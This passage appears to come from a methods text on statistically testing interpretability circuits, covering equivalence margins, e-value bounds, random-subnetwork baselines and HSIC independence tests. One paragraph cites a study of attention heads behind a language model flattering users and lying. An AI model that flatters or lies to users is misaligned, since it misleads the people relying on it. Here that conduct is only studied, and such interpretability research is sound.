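They applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations of the human answers. GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons, and the zero reference, which predicts no effect, passed on 72. Both passed on 42 of the same comparisons.

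GPT-4's predictions had some value. They had a correlation of 0.81 with the observed effects, and GPT-4 passed 16 comparisons that the zero reference failed. A simulation with the same noise but no response to the treatments would have passed only 1.58 such comparisons on average. The equivalence test alone showed little of this value, because many of the human effects were small relative to the margin.

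The zero reference can also fail too narrowly to be informative. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the human effect is 0.118 with a standard error of 0.05, so the zero reference just misses a margin of 0.2. A slightly noisy simulation with no real response would pass 43% of the time even though the zero reference fails. A circuit researcher should therefore want the empty circuit to fail by a large amount. It does in the running example, where ḡ + 1.645 × SE(g) is about 3.5 and no margin exceeds 0.6.

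Noise in the reference also sets a lower bound on usable margins when the two results being compared come from separate samples. Even a perfect simulation of unlimited size can't pass if δ is less than 1.645 × SE(g), because the human result is still uncertain. At a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, this ruled out a pass on 63% of the survey comparisons. A researcher who compared a circuit's score with a published network score whose standard error was 0.3 would need a margin of at least 0.49, just above the 0.48 from the 95-95 method. Running the circuit and the network on the same prompts removes this bound, because the test then depends only on the standard error of d(x).

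Testing the empty circuit also catches mistakes in the experiment. Schumi and Wittes imagine a drug trial in which faulty randomisation gives both groups the same mixture of the two drugs. The groups then have similar results, so the new drug passes however bad it is. An interpretability researcher would get the same kind of false pass if a programming error left the ablation switched off, because they would be comparing the whole network with itself. If a network does a task well and scores just as well with everything ablated, the ablation code most likely isn't working.

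## Reporting the smallest margin the data support

Every rule for choosing the margin δ gives a value that another researcher could dispute. Researchers can avoid the choice by reporting the smallest margin at which the circuit would have passed the test.

TOST passes a circuit if the 90% interval for the mean difference μ lies between -δ and δ. The smallest passing margin is therefore the distance from zero to the farther end of that interval:

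δ̂ = |d̄| + t × s/√n,

where t is the threshold for each one-sided test, about 1.65 in a large sample. In the running example, d̄ is -0.2 and s is 1.0. With 200 prompts, δ̂ is 0.2 + 1.65 × 0.071, or about 0.32. With 20 prompts it is 0.2 + 1.73 × 0.224, or about 0.59.

The margin δ̂ combines the estimated difference with its uncertainty. A circuit with the same standard deviation but an estimated difference of exactly zero on 29 prompts would also have a δ̂ of 0.32, so the estimate has to appear beside the margin.

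### Some margin always passes

Saying that the circuit passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.32 is uninformative if 0.32 was chosen because it was the smallest margin that passed. Campbell and Gustafson (2020) explain why in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*. Some margin is wide enough to pass whatever the data, so a researcher who always uses the smallest passing margin will declare every circuit equivalent. Even the empty circuit, which scores 3.0 below the network on average, would pass on 200 prompts with a margin of about 3.2.

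Campbell and Gustafson simulated cases between this extreme and a margin independent of the data. They drew two samples of 50 from populations whose means differed by 0.5. In some runs they set the margin to the smallest value that would pass, and in the others they drew it at random from values just below 0.5. The error rate rose with the correlation between the margin and the data, from α when the two were independent to 100% when the data determined the margin completely.

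The error rate here is the share of passes among runs in which the margin was too small. The design of the simulation implies that this rate is about 10% if the researcher fits the margin to the data in half of the runs. If they do so in nine runs out of ten, the rate is about 34%, which is too high for the test to be of much use.

A margin can be chosen late as long as the choice doesn't depend on the data. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, whose sponsor had specified no non-inferiority margin. The FDA's reviewer applied the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of a blood-sugar measure, and accepted non-inferiority because the interval ended at 0.3. But specifying a margin early doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. Two trials of the anticoagulant ximelagatran met their prespecified margin of 2 percentage points, but the FDA's advisers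 judged that margin too generous. The agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage.

European regulators have allowed a margin to be narrowed, but not widened, after the results are known. In their example, a generic drug has to be absorbed between 0.80 and 1.25 times as well as the original, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15. The maker may then claim the narrower range. If the interval had run from 0.75 to 1.20, the maker could not have widened the limits to fit it. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this policy would reward anyone who started with the widest margin regulators would accept and narrowed it later.

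The statistician Ng raised an objection in 2003. Suppose a second team repeats the circuit experiment with 200 new prompts and adopts the first team's smallest margin, 0.32, as its own margin. The two teams' smallest margins come from the same distribution, so the second is as likely to be above the first as below it. The second team therefore has only an even chance of confirming the result.

### A bound on the true difference

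Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, accept that the smallest passing margin makes a poor test. They argue that researchers should not treat equivalence as a testing problem in the first place. In their view δ̂ is an upper bound on the true difference, with the guarantee

P(|μ| < δ̂) ≥ 1 - α.

The guarantee follows from the ordinary TOST. The bound is wrong only if δ̂ is no larger than |μ|, and in that case TOST would also pass the circuit at a margin of |μ|. A circuit whose true difference equals the margin is not equivalent, and TOST passes such a circuit with probability at most α, so the bound is wrong with probability at most α.

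This is compatible with the 100% error rate in the simulation, because the two calculations use different denominators. A margin fitted to the data is smaller than the true difference in only about 5% of experiments, and the claim of equivalence is false in all of those. Campbell and Gustafson get 100% because they divide the number of false claims by the number of experiments in which the margin was too small, whereas Koobs and Koning get 5% because they divide it by the total number of experiments. It is therefore sound to state, at 95% confidence, that μ is within 0.32 of zero, but adding that the circuit passed gives no further information.

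Koobs and Koning trace the idea of reporting such a bound to work by Westlake in 1976. They note that later statisticians who computed δ̂ treated it as a description of the data rather than a replacement for the test.

### Choosing the error rate afterwards

The bound depends on the error rate α as well as the data. A researcher can plot the bound against α, and it shrinks as α grows. For the circuit on 200 prompts, the bound is 0.29 at α = 0.10 and 0.36 at α = 0.01. The error-rate guarantee holds at any point on the curve if the researcher fixed that α beforehand, but not if they chose the point after looking at the curve.

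Suppose a circuit's true shortfall is exactly 0.3, and a researcher hopes to report that it is smaller. They quote α = 0.01 whenever the bound at that level is 0.3 or below, and α = 0.05 otherwise. They make a wrong claim at 0.01 in 1% of experiments and at 0.05 in another 4%. A wrong claim at α = 0.01 is worse than one at α = 0.05, so Koobs and Koning in effect weight each wrong claim by 1/α. The average total weight per experiment is 1% × 100 + 4% × 20 = 1.8 for this researcher, compared with 5% × 20 = 1 for one who always uses 0.05.

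Koobs and Koning keep the average charge at 1 or below by building the curve from e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from the data whose average over repeated experiments is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis because, if that hypothesis is true, a value of 20 or more occurs on average in at most 1 of 20 experiments. The gambler's capital in Asiaee's confidence sequences also averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

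For each margin δ, the researcher computes an e-value e(δ) against the hypothesis that the true difference μ is at least δ in either direction. The bound at level α is the smallest δ for which e(δ) reaches 1/α. The researcher may choose α in any way after seeing the data. If the resulting bound is wrong, e(|μ|) is at least 1/α. The loss for a wrong claim, 1/α, is therefore at most e(|μ|), which has expected value at most 1.

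In symbols, for any level a chosen after seeing the data,

E[P(|μ| ≥ δ̂ₐ | a) / a] ≤ 1.

This guarantee applies to the average over experiments, so the claims quoted at α = 0.01 may be wrong more than 1% of the time.

### What the freedom costs

When d̄ is normally distributed with a known standard error, Koobs and Koning give the e-value as a ratio:

e(δ) = q(d̄) / (½φ(d̄ - δ) + ½φ(d̄ + δ)).

Here φ is the normal density with mean zero and standard deviation s/√n. The denominator measures how well a true difference of exactly δ or -δ predicts the observed mean. The numerator q measures how well differences inside the margin predict it, averaged with symmetric weights the researcher fixes in advance. The researcher can put all the weight on zero or spread it evenly between -δ and δ.

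Putting the 200-prompt example into this formula gives the following bounds.

| α | Ordinary bound, α fixed beforehand | E-value bound, weights spread evenly | E-value bound, all weight on zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With evenly spread weights, the freedom to choose α afterwards raises the bound at 0.05 from 0.32 to 0.39. If the estimate stayed at -0.2, the researcher would need about 610 prompts instead of 200 to lower the bound to 0.32 again. With all the weight on zero, no number of prompts would lower it that far. That e-value compares how well the data fit a difference of zero and a shortfall of δ, and an observed mean of -0.2 is closer to zero only if δ is above 0.4. Putting all the weight on zero is therefore a poor choice for circuits, which usually have some real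 shortfall.

A researcher who is content to fix α = 0.05 is better off with the ordinary bound, which is smaller than the e-value bound. E-values are more useful when several teams test the same circuit, because a researcher can multiply e-values from independent experiments. If a second team ran 200 new prompts and also found a mean of -0.2 with the same standard error, multiplying the two e-values at each margin would lower the evenly weighted bound at 0.05 from 0.39 to 0.35. For two analyses of the same prompts, the researcher has to average the e-values instead.

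The ratio formula is valid for distributions that are strictly totally positive of order 3. These include the normal distribution with known variance and the binomial, so the formula covers a disagreement rate measured over a fixed number of independent trials. The condition ensures that if the e-value averages 1 at the two edges of the margin, it averages no more than 1 anywhere outside the margin. Koobs and Koning construct a three-outcome example that violates the condition and for which the formula fails.

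When the standard deviation is unknown, as it is for most task scores, they instead compute one one-sided e-value for a shortfall and another for an excess, and keep the smaller. This version, which they call TOST-E, needs only the weaker condition that larger observations always favour larger values of μ. A third construction works for any model but is generally more conservative.

All of these versions still need a realistic model of d(x). The rare failures that can invalidate TOST are a particular problem for e-values, because a few enormous values can push an e-value's average above 1.

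### Bounds and decisions

Koobs and Koning recommend bounds because a decision maker can use them to calculate a worst-case loss for any decision, including one made after seeing the data. This requires that the loss from a decision never falls as the true difference |μ| grows. With probability at least 1 - α, |μ| is below δ̂, and the actual loss then can't exceed the loss at δ̂. Their example is a regulator who recommends how much of a food people should eat when it contains an unknown concentration of a harmful substance. An upper bound on the concentration gives the regulator an upper bound on the harm from each possible recommendation. A regulator who knew only that the concentration had passed a test at some fixed limit could bound the harm much less precisely.

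They agree that a fixed-margin test is enough when the loss has only two levels and switches between them at δ, but they think such cases are rare. If decisions often depended on a single margin, they argue, researchers would not find the margin so hard to choose. They conclude that regulators should stop demanding verdicts at fixed margins.

This last inference is weaker than the rest. A researcher may struggle to choose δ because nobody knows how much a given error would matter, and in that case the loss function is unknown too. Using the bound then requires more knowledge than using a margin, because the decision maker has to know the loss at every possible difference. For circuits, how much a shortfall of 0.32 in the logit difference matters depends on whether someone wants to edit the network, monitor it or just understand it.

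Claiming that a circuit has been validated also requires a yes-or-no decision. The circuit passes if its bound, say 0.32, is smaller than the margin, which is the amount of error considered acceptable. The margin should not be chosen to fit the result. Campbell and Gustafson suggest that an independent party set it, because researchers have an incentive to publish. Journal reviewers could do this before an experiment begins.

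### Two studies that report bounds

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* altered activations inside language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. It measured their success by the probability that a report from an altered run indicates a change more strongly than a report from an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 50%, and the pooled estimate was about 50.07%. The paper inverts TOST to find the smallest margin around chance that the data support, rather than choosing a margin itself. The advantage over chance is below 0.11 percentage points at α = 0.05, below 0.125 at α = 0.01 and below 0.15 at α = 0.0001.

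The choice of margin hardly matters here, because an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point would be useless to anyone monitoring a model. However, the bound is based on 11,216 pairs of runs from only two of the study's eight models, and it excludes pairs in which a model gave an unreadable answer. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of a change, which the same paper calls defensible, reverses the sign of the estimate and moves it by 32 times its original size on a related scale. The standard error behind the bound accounts for sampling noise but not for the choice of how to treat unreadable answers.

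In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied how the scores that language models give research proposals change when a newer version of the model replaces an older one. For results that showed no clear effect, they report the estimate, its 95% interval, the smallest margin at which an equivalence test would pass, and the smallest effect the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. Two of their results, in standard deviations of the scores, show how much these figures can differ.

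| Question | Objects scored | Estimate | 95% interval | Smallest margin | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does giving both versions the same facts close the gap between them? | 128 | 0.060 | -0.039 to 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| Does a list of known defects close the gap in a third model family? | 33 | -0.082 | -0.493 to 0.329 | 0.427 | 0.588 |

Zhang and Yang call the margins exclusion bounds. They rule out effects at least that large at α = 0.05 but do not declare equivalence, because the margins came from the data. They call the second result inconclusive because its bound is larger than any margin they could defend. That judgement relies on a rough idea of an acceptable margin, though they never had to state one.

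They add that each bound applies only to the conditions tested. In one of their experiments, a model revised proposals over six rounds, and they caution that effects too small to detect there could accumulate over many more rounds. Similarly, a circuit's bound applies only to the ablation scheme and prompt source used in the test.

### A report for a circuit

A similar table for the running example would contain these figures, all at α = 0.05 and with d(x) assumed to be roughly normal.

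| | 20 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from the network | -0.2 | -0.2 |
| 90% interval | -0.59 to 0.19 | -0.32 to -0.08 |
| Smallest supported margin | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Largest plausible loss, as a share of the network's gain | 20% | 11% |
| Upper bound on the mean of \|d(x)\| | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Difference detectable with 80% power | 0.63 | 0.20 |

To express the margin as a share of the gain, the researcher inverts the synthesis test in the same way, finding the smallest loss k at which d̄ + kḡ is at least 1.65 times its standard error. With 200 prompts, a mean gain ḡ of 3.0 and a standard error of 0.3 for that gain, k is 0.109. This figure allows for the noise in the network's own score. Dividing 0.32 by 3.0 gives nearly the same answer here but ignores that noise.

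The bound on the mean of |d(x)| includes errors that cancel in μ. On 200 prompts, the circuit's average score is within 0.32 of the network's, but its mean absolute error could be as large as 0.89.

The researcher could then write: "On prompts from this generator, with mean ablation, the circuit scored 0.2 below the network on average. At 95% confidence, the true mean difference is less than 0.32." Converting the bound into a change in probability would also help. If only the two names are possible, lowering a logit difference of 3.0 by 0.32 reduces the probability of the right name from 95.3% to 93.6%.

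Readers can apply their own standards to this report, as long as they set them without reference to the result.

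## Random subnetworks as a yardstick in place of a margin

Readers must still decide whether a bound of 0.32 on the mean difference is small. Shi and colleagues proposed tests that avoid this decision by comparing the circuit with random subnetworks of the same network. They argue that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without such a reference point.

### Sufficiency: closer to the network than random circuits

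The sufficiency test asks whether the circuit matches the network more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. Let E be the circuit's error, which is the mean of d(x)² over the prompts, and let E′ be the error of a random circuit. The null hypothesis is

P(E < E′) < 0.9.

Shi and colleagues build a random circuit by taking random walks along the network's edges from the input to the output. They start with an empty circuit and add the edges on each path until it has at least k edges, where the researcher chooses k. A larger k makes the test harder to pass, because a random circuit with most of the network's edges may behave much like the network.

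Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits and count how many have a larger error than the candidate. If the candidate wins w times, the p-value is the probability of at least w wins when the true rate is 0.9:

p = Σ C(100, j) × 0.9^j × 0.1^(100-j), summed over j from w to 100.

The candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits, because p is 0.024 with 96 wins and 0.058 with 95. Rejecting the null hypothesis now counts in the candidate's favour, so a researcher can't help it pass by drawing fewer random circuits. With fewer than 29 random circuits, even a candidate that beats them all would fail.

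The sample size here is the number of random circuits, not the number of prompts. All the circuits run on the same prompts, so drawing more circuits doesn't reduce the noise from a small set of prompts. The induction circuit's ranking could still be misleading because it is based on 40 sequences.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the whole model's size, while for the induction and docstring circuits this held at 30%. A random circuit is more likely to contain all of a small circuit than all of a large one, so the higher percentage doesn't make the first two circuits better. For example, if a random circuit kept each edge independently with probability 0.9, it would contain a given 10-edge circuit 35% of the time, but a given 100-edge circuit less than once in 30,000 draws.

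Shi and colleagues therefore also estimated how often a random circuit of each size contains the whole candidate. If the candidate alone carries out the task, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when it contains the candidate. The results roughly followed this pattern, more closely for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit.

### Partial necessity and an odd result

In the partial necessity test, the researcher knocks out the candidate circuit, measures the complement's error, and does the same for each random circuit. The null hypothesis is that, at most 90% of the time, knocking out the candidate does more damage than knocking out a random circuit. The partial necessity test has a weaker requirement than the independence test, which requires that the complement's score carry no information about the network's score.

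The random circuits can come from the candidate's complement or from the whole network. Those from the whole network may share edges with the candidate. Shi and colleagues tried both, using random circuits the same size as the candidate.

| Circuit | Worse to knock out than random circuits from its complement | Worse to knock out than random circuits from the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | yes | yes |
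| Indirect object | yes | yes |
| Greater-than | yes | yes |
| Docstring | yes | no |

They then made the random circuits larger, expecting to find a size at which knocking one out did more damage than knocking out the candidate. They found no such size for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, where even knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone.

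This happened when activations were replaced with values from an altered prompt, but not when they were replaced with zeros. This may be because replacing every activation gives a coherent run on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations mixes two runs. Suppose the network scores 3 on a Mary-and-John sentence. If every activation comes from a sentence about other people, nothing in the activations favours either name, so the score is about 0 and the squared error is 9. If only the circuit's activations come from that sentence, the remaining components still process the original one, in which "John" occurs twice. If they shift the output towards "John" enough to lower the score to -1, the squared error is 16.

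Shi and colleagues considered another explanation, that every edge in the circuit is essential, so removing any of them does about the same damage. Their minimality results are evidence against it, since many of the edges were dispensable. They conclude that the knockout effect alone can't establish a circuit's quality. The "yes" entries for these two circuits in the last column are weak evidence, because even removing the whole network would have counted as less damaging.

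### Minimality: edges on a path that should not matter

A minimal circuit has no unnecessary edges. To measure how much an edge matters, the researcher removes it and averages the absolute change in c(x) over the prompts. Removing even a useless edge is likely to change c(x), so the researcher needs to know by how much.

Shi and colleagues obtain this reference from inflated circuits, which they make by adding one random path to the candidate circuit, with at least one edge that the circuit lacks. They then remove one of the new edges at random and measure the change. They assume that the added path contributes nothing to the task, so these changes show the effect of removing an unnecessary edge. They repeat the procedure 10,000 times for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits and 1,000 times for the others.

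The null hypothesis for each edge is that, in over 90% of comparisons, removing it changes the score more than removing a random added edge does. If the researcher rejects this hypothesis for any edge, the circuit is not minimal. As in the sign-based equivalence test, the circuit passes by default, so fewer comparisons make a pass more likely.

Shi and colleagues correct for testing many edges by dividing α by the number of edges (the Bonferroni correction), as Asiaee did for many candidates. This makes it easier for a circuit to pass, but only slightly when there are 1,000 reference edges. With the correction, an edge in a 100-edge circuit counts as unnecessary if it beats fewer than about 87% of the reference edges, instead of about 88%.

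The compiled circuits and the induction circuit passed, but the indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed. Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the two failing circuits, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's edges with little change in faithfulness. The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to complications such as heads that work against the right answer.

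The paper's summary table and main text describe the docstring circuit as minimal, but its appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing. The appendix adds that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differed significantly from the reference edges. Under the stated rule, a single unnecessary edge is enough for a circuit to fail, so the two verdicts can't both be right.

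According to the main text, some docstring edges can also be removed without affecting faithfulness, because removing the reference edges changed almost nothing. An edge with a tiny effect can still have a larger effect than the reference edges. The opposite error is possible if the assumption about the added paths is false. When a circuit lacks something the network uses, a random path may supply it, and the circuit's own edges will look unimportant by comparison.

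Removing one edge at a time also gives misleading results when edges back each other up. If either of two edges can do the same job, removing one changes little, so the test classifies both as unnecessary although the circuit needs one of them. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion avoids this error by testing whether a component matters after some set of others is removed, but it requires a search over many possible sets, which Shi and colleagues designed their test to avoid.

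### Better than chance can still be far from the network

Beating random circuits does not bound a circuit's error. In the running example, the network's mean gain over the corrupted baseline is 3.0. Small random circuits will often do no better than that baseline, so they fall short of the network by about 3.0 on average. A circuit that fell short by 2.5 on every prompt would beat nearly all of them while keeping only a sixth of the gain. Conversely, if nearly all random circuits of some large size came within 0.01 of the network on every prompt, a circuit of that size that was off by 0.02 would fail.

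*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges, and scored each circuit from 0, for an empty circuit, to 1, for a perfect match with the network's output probabilities. On seven tasks that the agent had not seen in training, its circuits scored between 0.83 and 0.997. Random subnetworks of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven. The circuits contained 480 to 1,175 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges, and a random selection of so few is unlikely to include a working mechanism. Comparison with random subnetworks therefore can't distinguish the agent's best circuits from its worst, and a circuit that scored 0.1 would also have beaten them.

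*Query Circuits* (2025) reports that random circuits can score above zero on a normalised measure of faithfulness, reaching about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and ARC Challenge, two multiple-choice exams. A circuit that scored 0.2 on those tasks would therefore be no better than some random circuits.

A result many standard deviations from chance isn't necessarily a large effect either. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. They selected sets of 100 attention heads in 12 ways, according to which parts of an image the heads attended to. They then stopped each set from attending to the image and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus any drop on an unrelated image. For the two most necessary sets, this net drop was 0.116 and 0.126. Both were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the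 average of 250 random sets, because the random sets all scored close to zero.

Kadir and Sonntag also steered the heads, forcing them to attend to the part of an image that held the right answer or to a part that held a wrong one. They scored each set of heads by the difference this made to the probability of the right answer. Single random sets scored from -0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than its random counterparts. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used a single random set for comparison, but with a spread this wide, a low-scoring random set could make almost any selection look good.

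### How to draw the random circuits

The number of draws matters more when a researcher tests several circuits. Kadir and Sonntag compute the p-value as (b + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of random sets and b is the number that score at least as high as the selected one. Their correction for testing 12 selections multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 = 0.048 before correction, so no selection could have passed. With 250 random sets, the smallest possible corrected value is 12/251 = 0.048, just below α. Only the two most necessary sets reached this minimum.

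Comparing a circuit with the average of random sets is a weaker test than ranking it among them. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that removing the highest-ranked weights increased the loss more than the mean of matched random controls in 16 of 18 cases. Removing a set of weights can increase the loss by more than that mean but by less than many of the individual controls.

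The random circuits should also resemble the candidate in ways that aren't part of the claim. The random walks of Shi and colleagues ensure that every edge lies on a route from input to output, but they may favour some parts of the network. If each step were equally likely to go to any component that the current one feeds, a given last-layer head in GPT-2 small would be on about 7% of the paths and a given first-layer head on only 0.6%. Small random circuits would then consist mostly of late components, which could make a candidate with important early heads look better or worse than it is.

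A common remedy is to draw the random components from the same layers as the real ones. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studied whether the attention heads most important for flattering a user are also the most important for lying. Important heads for both tasks may cluster in the same layers, which would produce some overlap even if heads were chosen at random within each layer. The paper therefore shuffled the head labels only within layers. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the two tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, and none of 10,000 shuffles gave an overlap that large.

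Li and colleagues also matched random sets by layer in their study of how a network responds to the number of times two symbols occur. They selected eight heads using prompts made of symbols, then tested them on questions about written reports. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the random sets. In a further experiment, they drew some random sets from the 48 heads that had survived an early stage of the search, and others from heads in the same layers with outputs of similar size. Comparison with each kind of set tests a different claim. For instance, if the selected heads had a larger effect than random sets from the 48, that would show that the last stage of the search had improved the selection.

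The ranking depends on the ablation scheme. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared discovered circuits of equal size and checked whether the more faithful ones also behaved better on held-out prompts. In one group of circuits, the misranking rate was 24.4% when the ablated parts took values from other inputs and 46.2% when they took mean values, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discovered circuits are probably harder to rank against each other than against random ones, but a researcher should still check that a sufficiency result holds under more than one scheme.

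### Repeating the whole search under a null hypothesis

A selected circuit also has an advantage over a random one because a researcher searched for it, so part of its score may be luck. A selection-matched null accounts for this by repeating the entire search on data with the effect removed.

Li and colleagues did this for Pythia-410M. Their prompts came in pairs, one with many copies of a symbol and one with few, and they measured how the network's preference between two answer words differed within each pair. In each of 99 trials, they swapped the labels "many" and "few" in each pair with probability 1/2, then reran the whole procedure, from ranking the heads to choosing and testing a final set. Their statistic averages how much of the difference they could remove by zeroing the chosen heads and how much they could reproduce by replacing the heads' outputs.

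The statistic was 2.69 with the true labels, and none of the 99 trials with swapped labels reached it. The p-value is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01, the smallest possible with that many trials. The true probability of reaching 2.69 with swapped labels could be as high as 3.7%, the upper end of a 95% interval. Li and colleagues could apply the test only to the random ordering of the symbols, one of the four orderings they used. The other three produce the same pair of prompts every time, so there are no separate pairs to swap.

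They note that rejecting this null hypothesis doesn't show that the mechanism is unique. Rejecting it also reveals little about how good the chosen heads are, because the statistic can't exceed the size of the difference between the two groups of prompts, and random swapping makes that difference small. With 96 pairs that each differ by about 3, the difference after swapping would usually be within 0.6 of zero. A set of heads that accounted for only a third of the network's response would score about 1 with the true labels, which would probably exceed the scores from all 99 trials.

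The researcher could test the choice of heads more directly by repeating the search with the true labels but without the heads it chose the first time. Both sets would have benefited equally from a search, so a large gap between their scores would be evidence that the first set is special.

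## Independence and conditional independence tests of what was left out

A circuit can match its network closely and beat nearly every random subnetwork even when its complement, the rest of the network, contains a second copy of the same mechanism. Finding that copy requires examining the complement. Shi and colleagues' independence test checks whether the complement's score on a prompt carries information about the network's score on that prompt. They reason that it should carry none if the circuit alone performs the task.

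### Comparing two lists of scores

Let h(x) be the complement's score on prompt x. The null hypothesis is that h(x) and m(x) are independent over the task's prompts. The researcher runs the complement and the whole network on the same n prompts, which gives two lists of scores.

An ordinary correlation could miss a relation between the lists. If the complement scored high whenever the network's score was far from average in either direction, the correlation could be zero. Shi and colleagues instead use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which compares pairs of prompts. For prompts i and j, the similarity of the network's scores is

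K_ij = exp(-(m(x_i) - m(x_j))² / (2ρ²)).

This is 1 when the scores are equal and close to 0 when they differ by much more than the bandwidth ρ. L_ij is the same quantity for the complement's scores. The researcher then centres each table of similarities, subtracting the row mean and the column mean from every entry and adding back the overall mean. A positive entry now marks a pair that is more alike than usual. With K̃ and L̃ for the centred tables,

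HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K̃_ij L̃_ij, summed over all i and j.

HSIC is large when prompts with similar network scores also have similar complement scores. With this similarity function and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two scores are independent.

To make the arithmetic easy, suppose each score is either high or low, and use a cruder similarity that is 1 if two scores match and 0 otherwise. The network scores high, high, low, low on four prompts. If the complement has the same scores, every product in the sum is 0.25, so HSIC is 0.25. If the complement scores high, low, high, low, half of the products are 0.25 and half are -0.25, so HSIC is 0.

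To obtain a p-value, the researcher shuffles one list many times and recomputes HSIC after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any link between the lists, so the recomputed values are those that arise by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an HSIC at least as large as the observed one. In the four-prompt example, a third of all shuffles also give 0.25, so even perfect agreement has a p-value of 1/3.

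### Results for the six circuits

As in the sign-based equivalence test, a circuit passes if the researcher keeps the null hypothesis.

| Circuit | Replacement for ablated parts | HSIC | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | zeros | 0.000 | 1.000 | passes |
| Tracr, proportion | zeros | 0.000 | 1.000 | passes |
| Induction | zeros | 0.001 | 0.669 | passes |
| Indirect object | values from an altered prompt | 0.001 | 0.01 | fails |
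| Docstring | values from an altered prompt | 0.001 | 0.01 | fails |
| Greater-than | values from an altered prompt | 0.000 | 0.000 | fails |

The greater-than circuit has the strongest evidence of dependence but a smaller HSIC than the induction circuit. HSIC depends on how widely the scores vary relative to the bandwidth, so its raw size can't be compared between tasks.

The compiled circuits pass because their task score is constant. The score m(x) is the distance from the right output, and a correctly compiled network is always right, so m(x) is zero on every input. A constant is independent of everything, so any circuit in such a network would pass. The reported p-values of 1.000 fit this explanation, because HSIC would be zero before and after every shuffle. The published algorithm counts only shuffles with a strictly larger HSIC, which would give p = 0 here, so the code that was run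 evidently counts ties.

The induction result rests on only 40 sequences, so failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that it is true. With 40 pairs of scores, an ordinary correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time, and HSIC is unlikely to do better on a linear relation.

All three circuits that passed had their ablated parts set to zero, and all three that failed had them set to values from an altered prompt. Zeros may disrupt the complement so badly that its score is mostly noise, which would make it independent of the network's score whether or not the circuit was complete. Six circuits are too few to separate this effect from differences between the circuits, but testing each circuit with both kinds of ablation would help.

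### An able complement that passes and an ignorant one that fails

A circuit can pass the independence test even when its complement can do the task. Suppose the complement scores 2.5 on every Mary-and-John prompt, while the network's score varies around 3.0. The complement gives the right name odds of about 12 to 1, so knocking out the circuit has done little harm. But the complement's score is constant, so HSIC is zero and the circuit passes. A researcher can catch this by also testing whether the complement's mean gain over the corrupted baseline, the mean of h(x) - b(x), is below a margin δ.

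The opposite error happens when some prompts are easier than others. In the greater-than task, the score is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. A complement that ignores the prompt might give each of the 100 two-digit endings a probability of 1%. If the war began in 1902, the complement scores 0.97 - 0.03 = 0.94, because 97 of the endings are later. If the war began in 1998, only one ending is later, and the complement scores 0.01 - 0.99 = -0.98.

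This complement has no information about the starting year, yet its score falls steadily as that year gets later. If the network also scores lower on late years, where few answers are valid, the two scores are dependent and the circuit fails the test. This may partly explain why the real greater-than circuit failed. Among prompts with the same starting year, the imaginary complement's score is constant, so the dependence disappears.

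### What to hold fixed

Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither carries any information about the other. Researchers can apply this idea to a simplified model in several ways.

| Compared quantities | Held fixed | Meaning of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Complement's score and network's score | features of the prompt, such as the starting year | the complement carries no information about the network's success beyond what those features explain |
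| Network's output and its input | values of the simpler model's variables | those variables capture everything in the input that affects the output |
| Simplified model's error d(x) and the input | nothing further, since the subtraction has removed the model's prediction | the errors follow no pattern |

The test of whether d(x) is independent of the input needs to be paired with an equivalence test, because a circuit that scores exactly 5 below the network on every prompt has a constant error, which is independent of the input.

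When the fixed quantity has only a few values, the researcher can shuffle the scores only among prompts that share a value, such as prompts from the same template, and compute HSIC within each group. This is harder with starting years, because 200 prompts give only about two per year, which leaves almost nothing to shuffle. Grouping the years by decade gives larger groups, but the imaginary complement's score still falls by 0.18 between 1940 and 1949, so some of the spurious dependence remains. With several features, the groups quickly become too small, since ten features cut into three ranges each give 59,049 combinations.

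### A kernel test that removes the features

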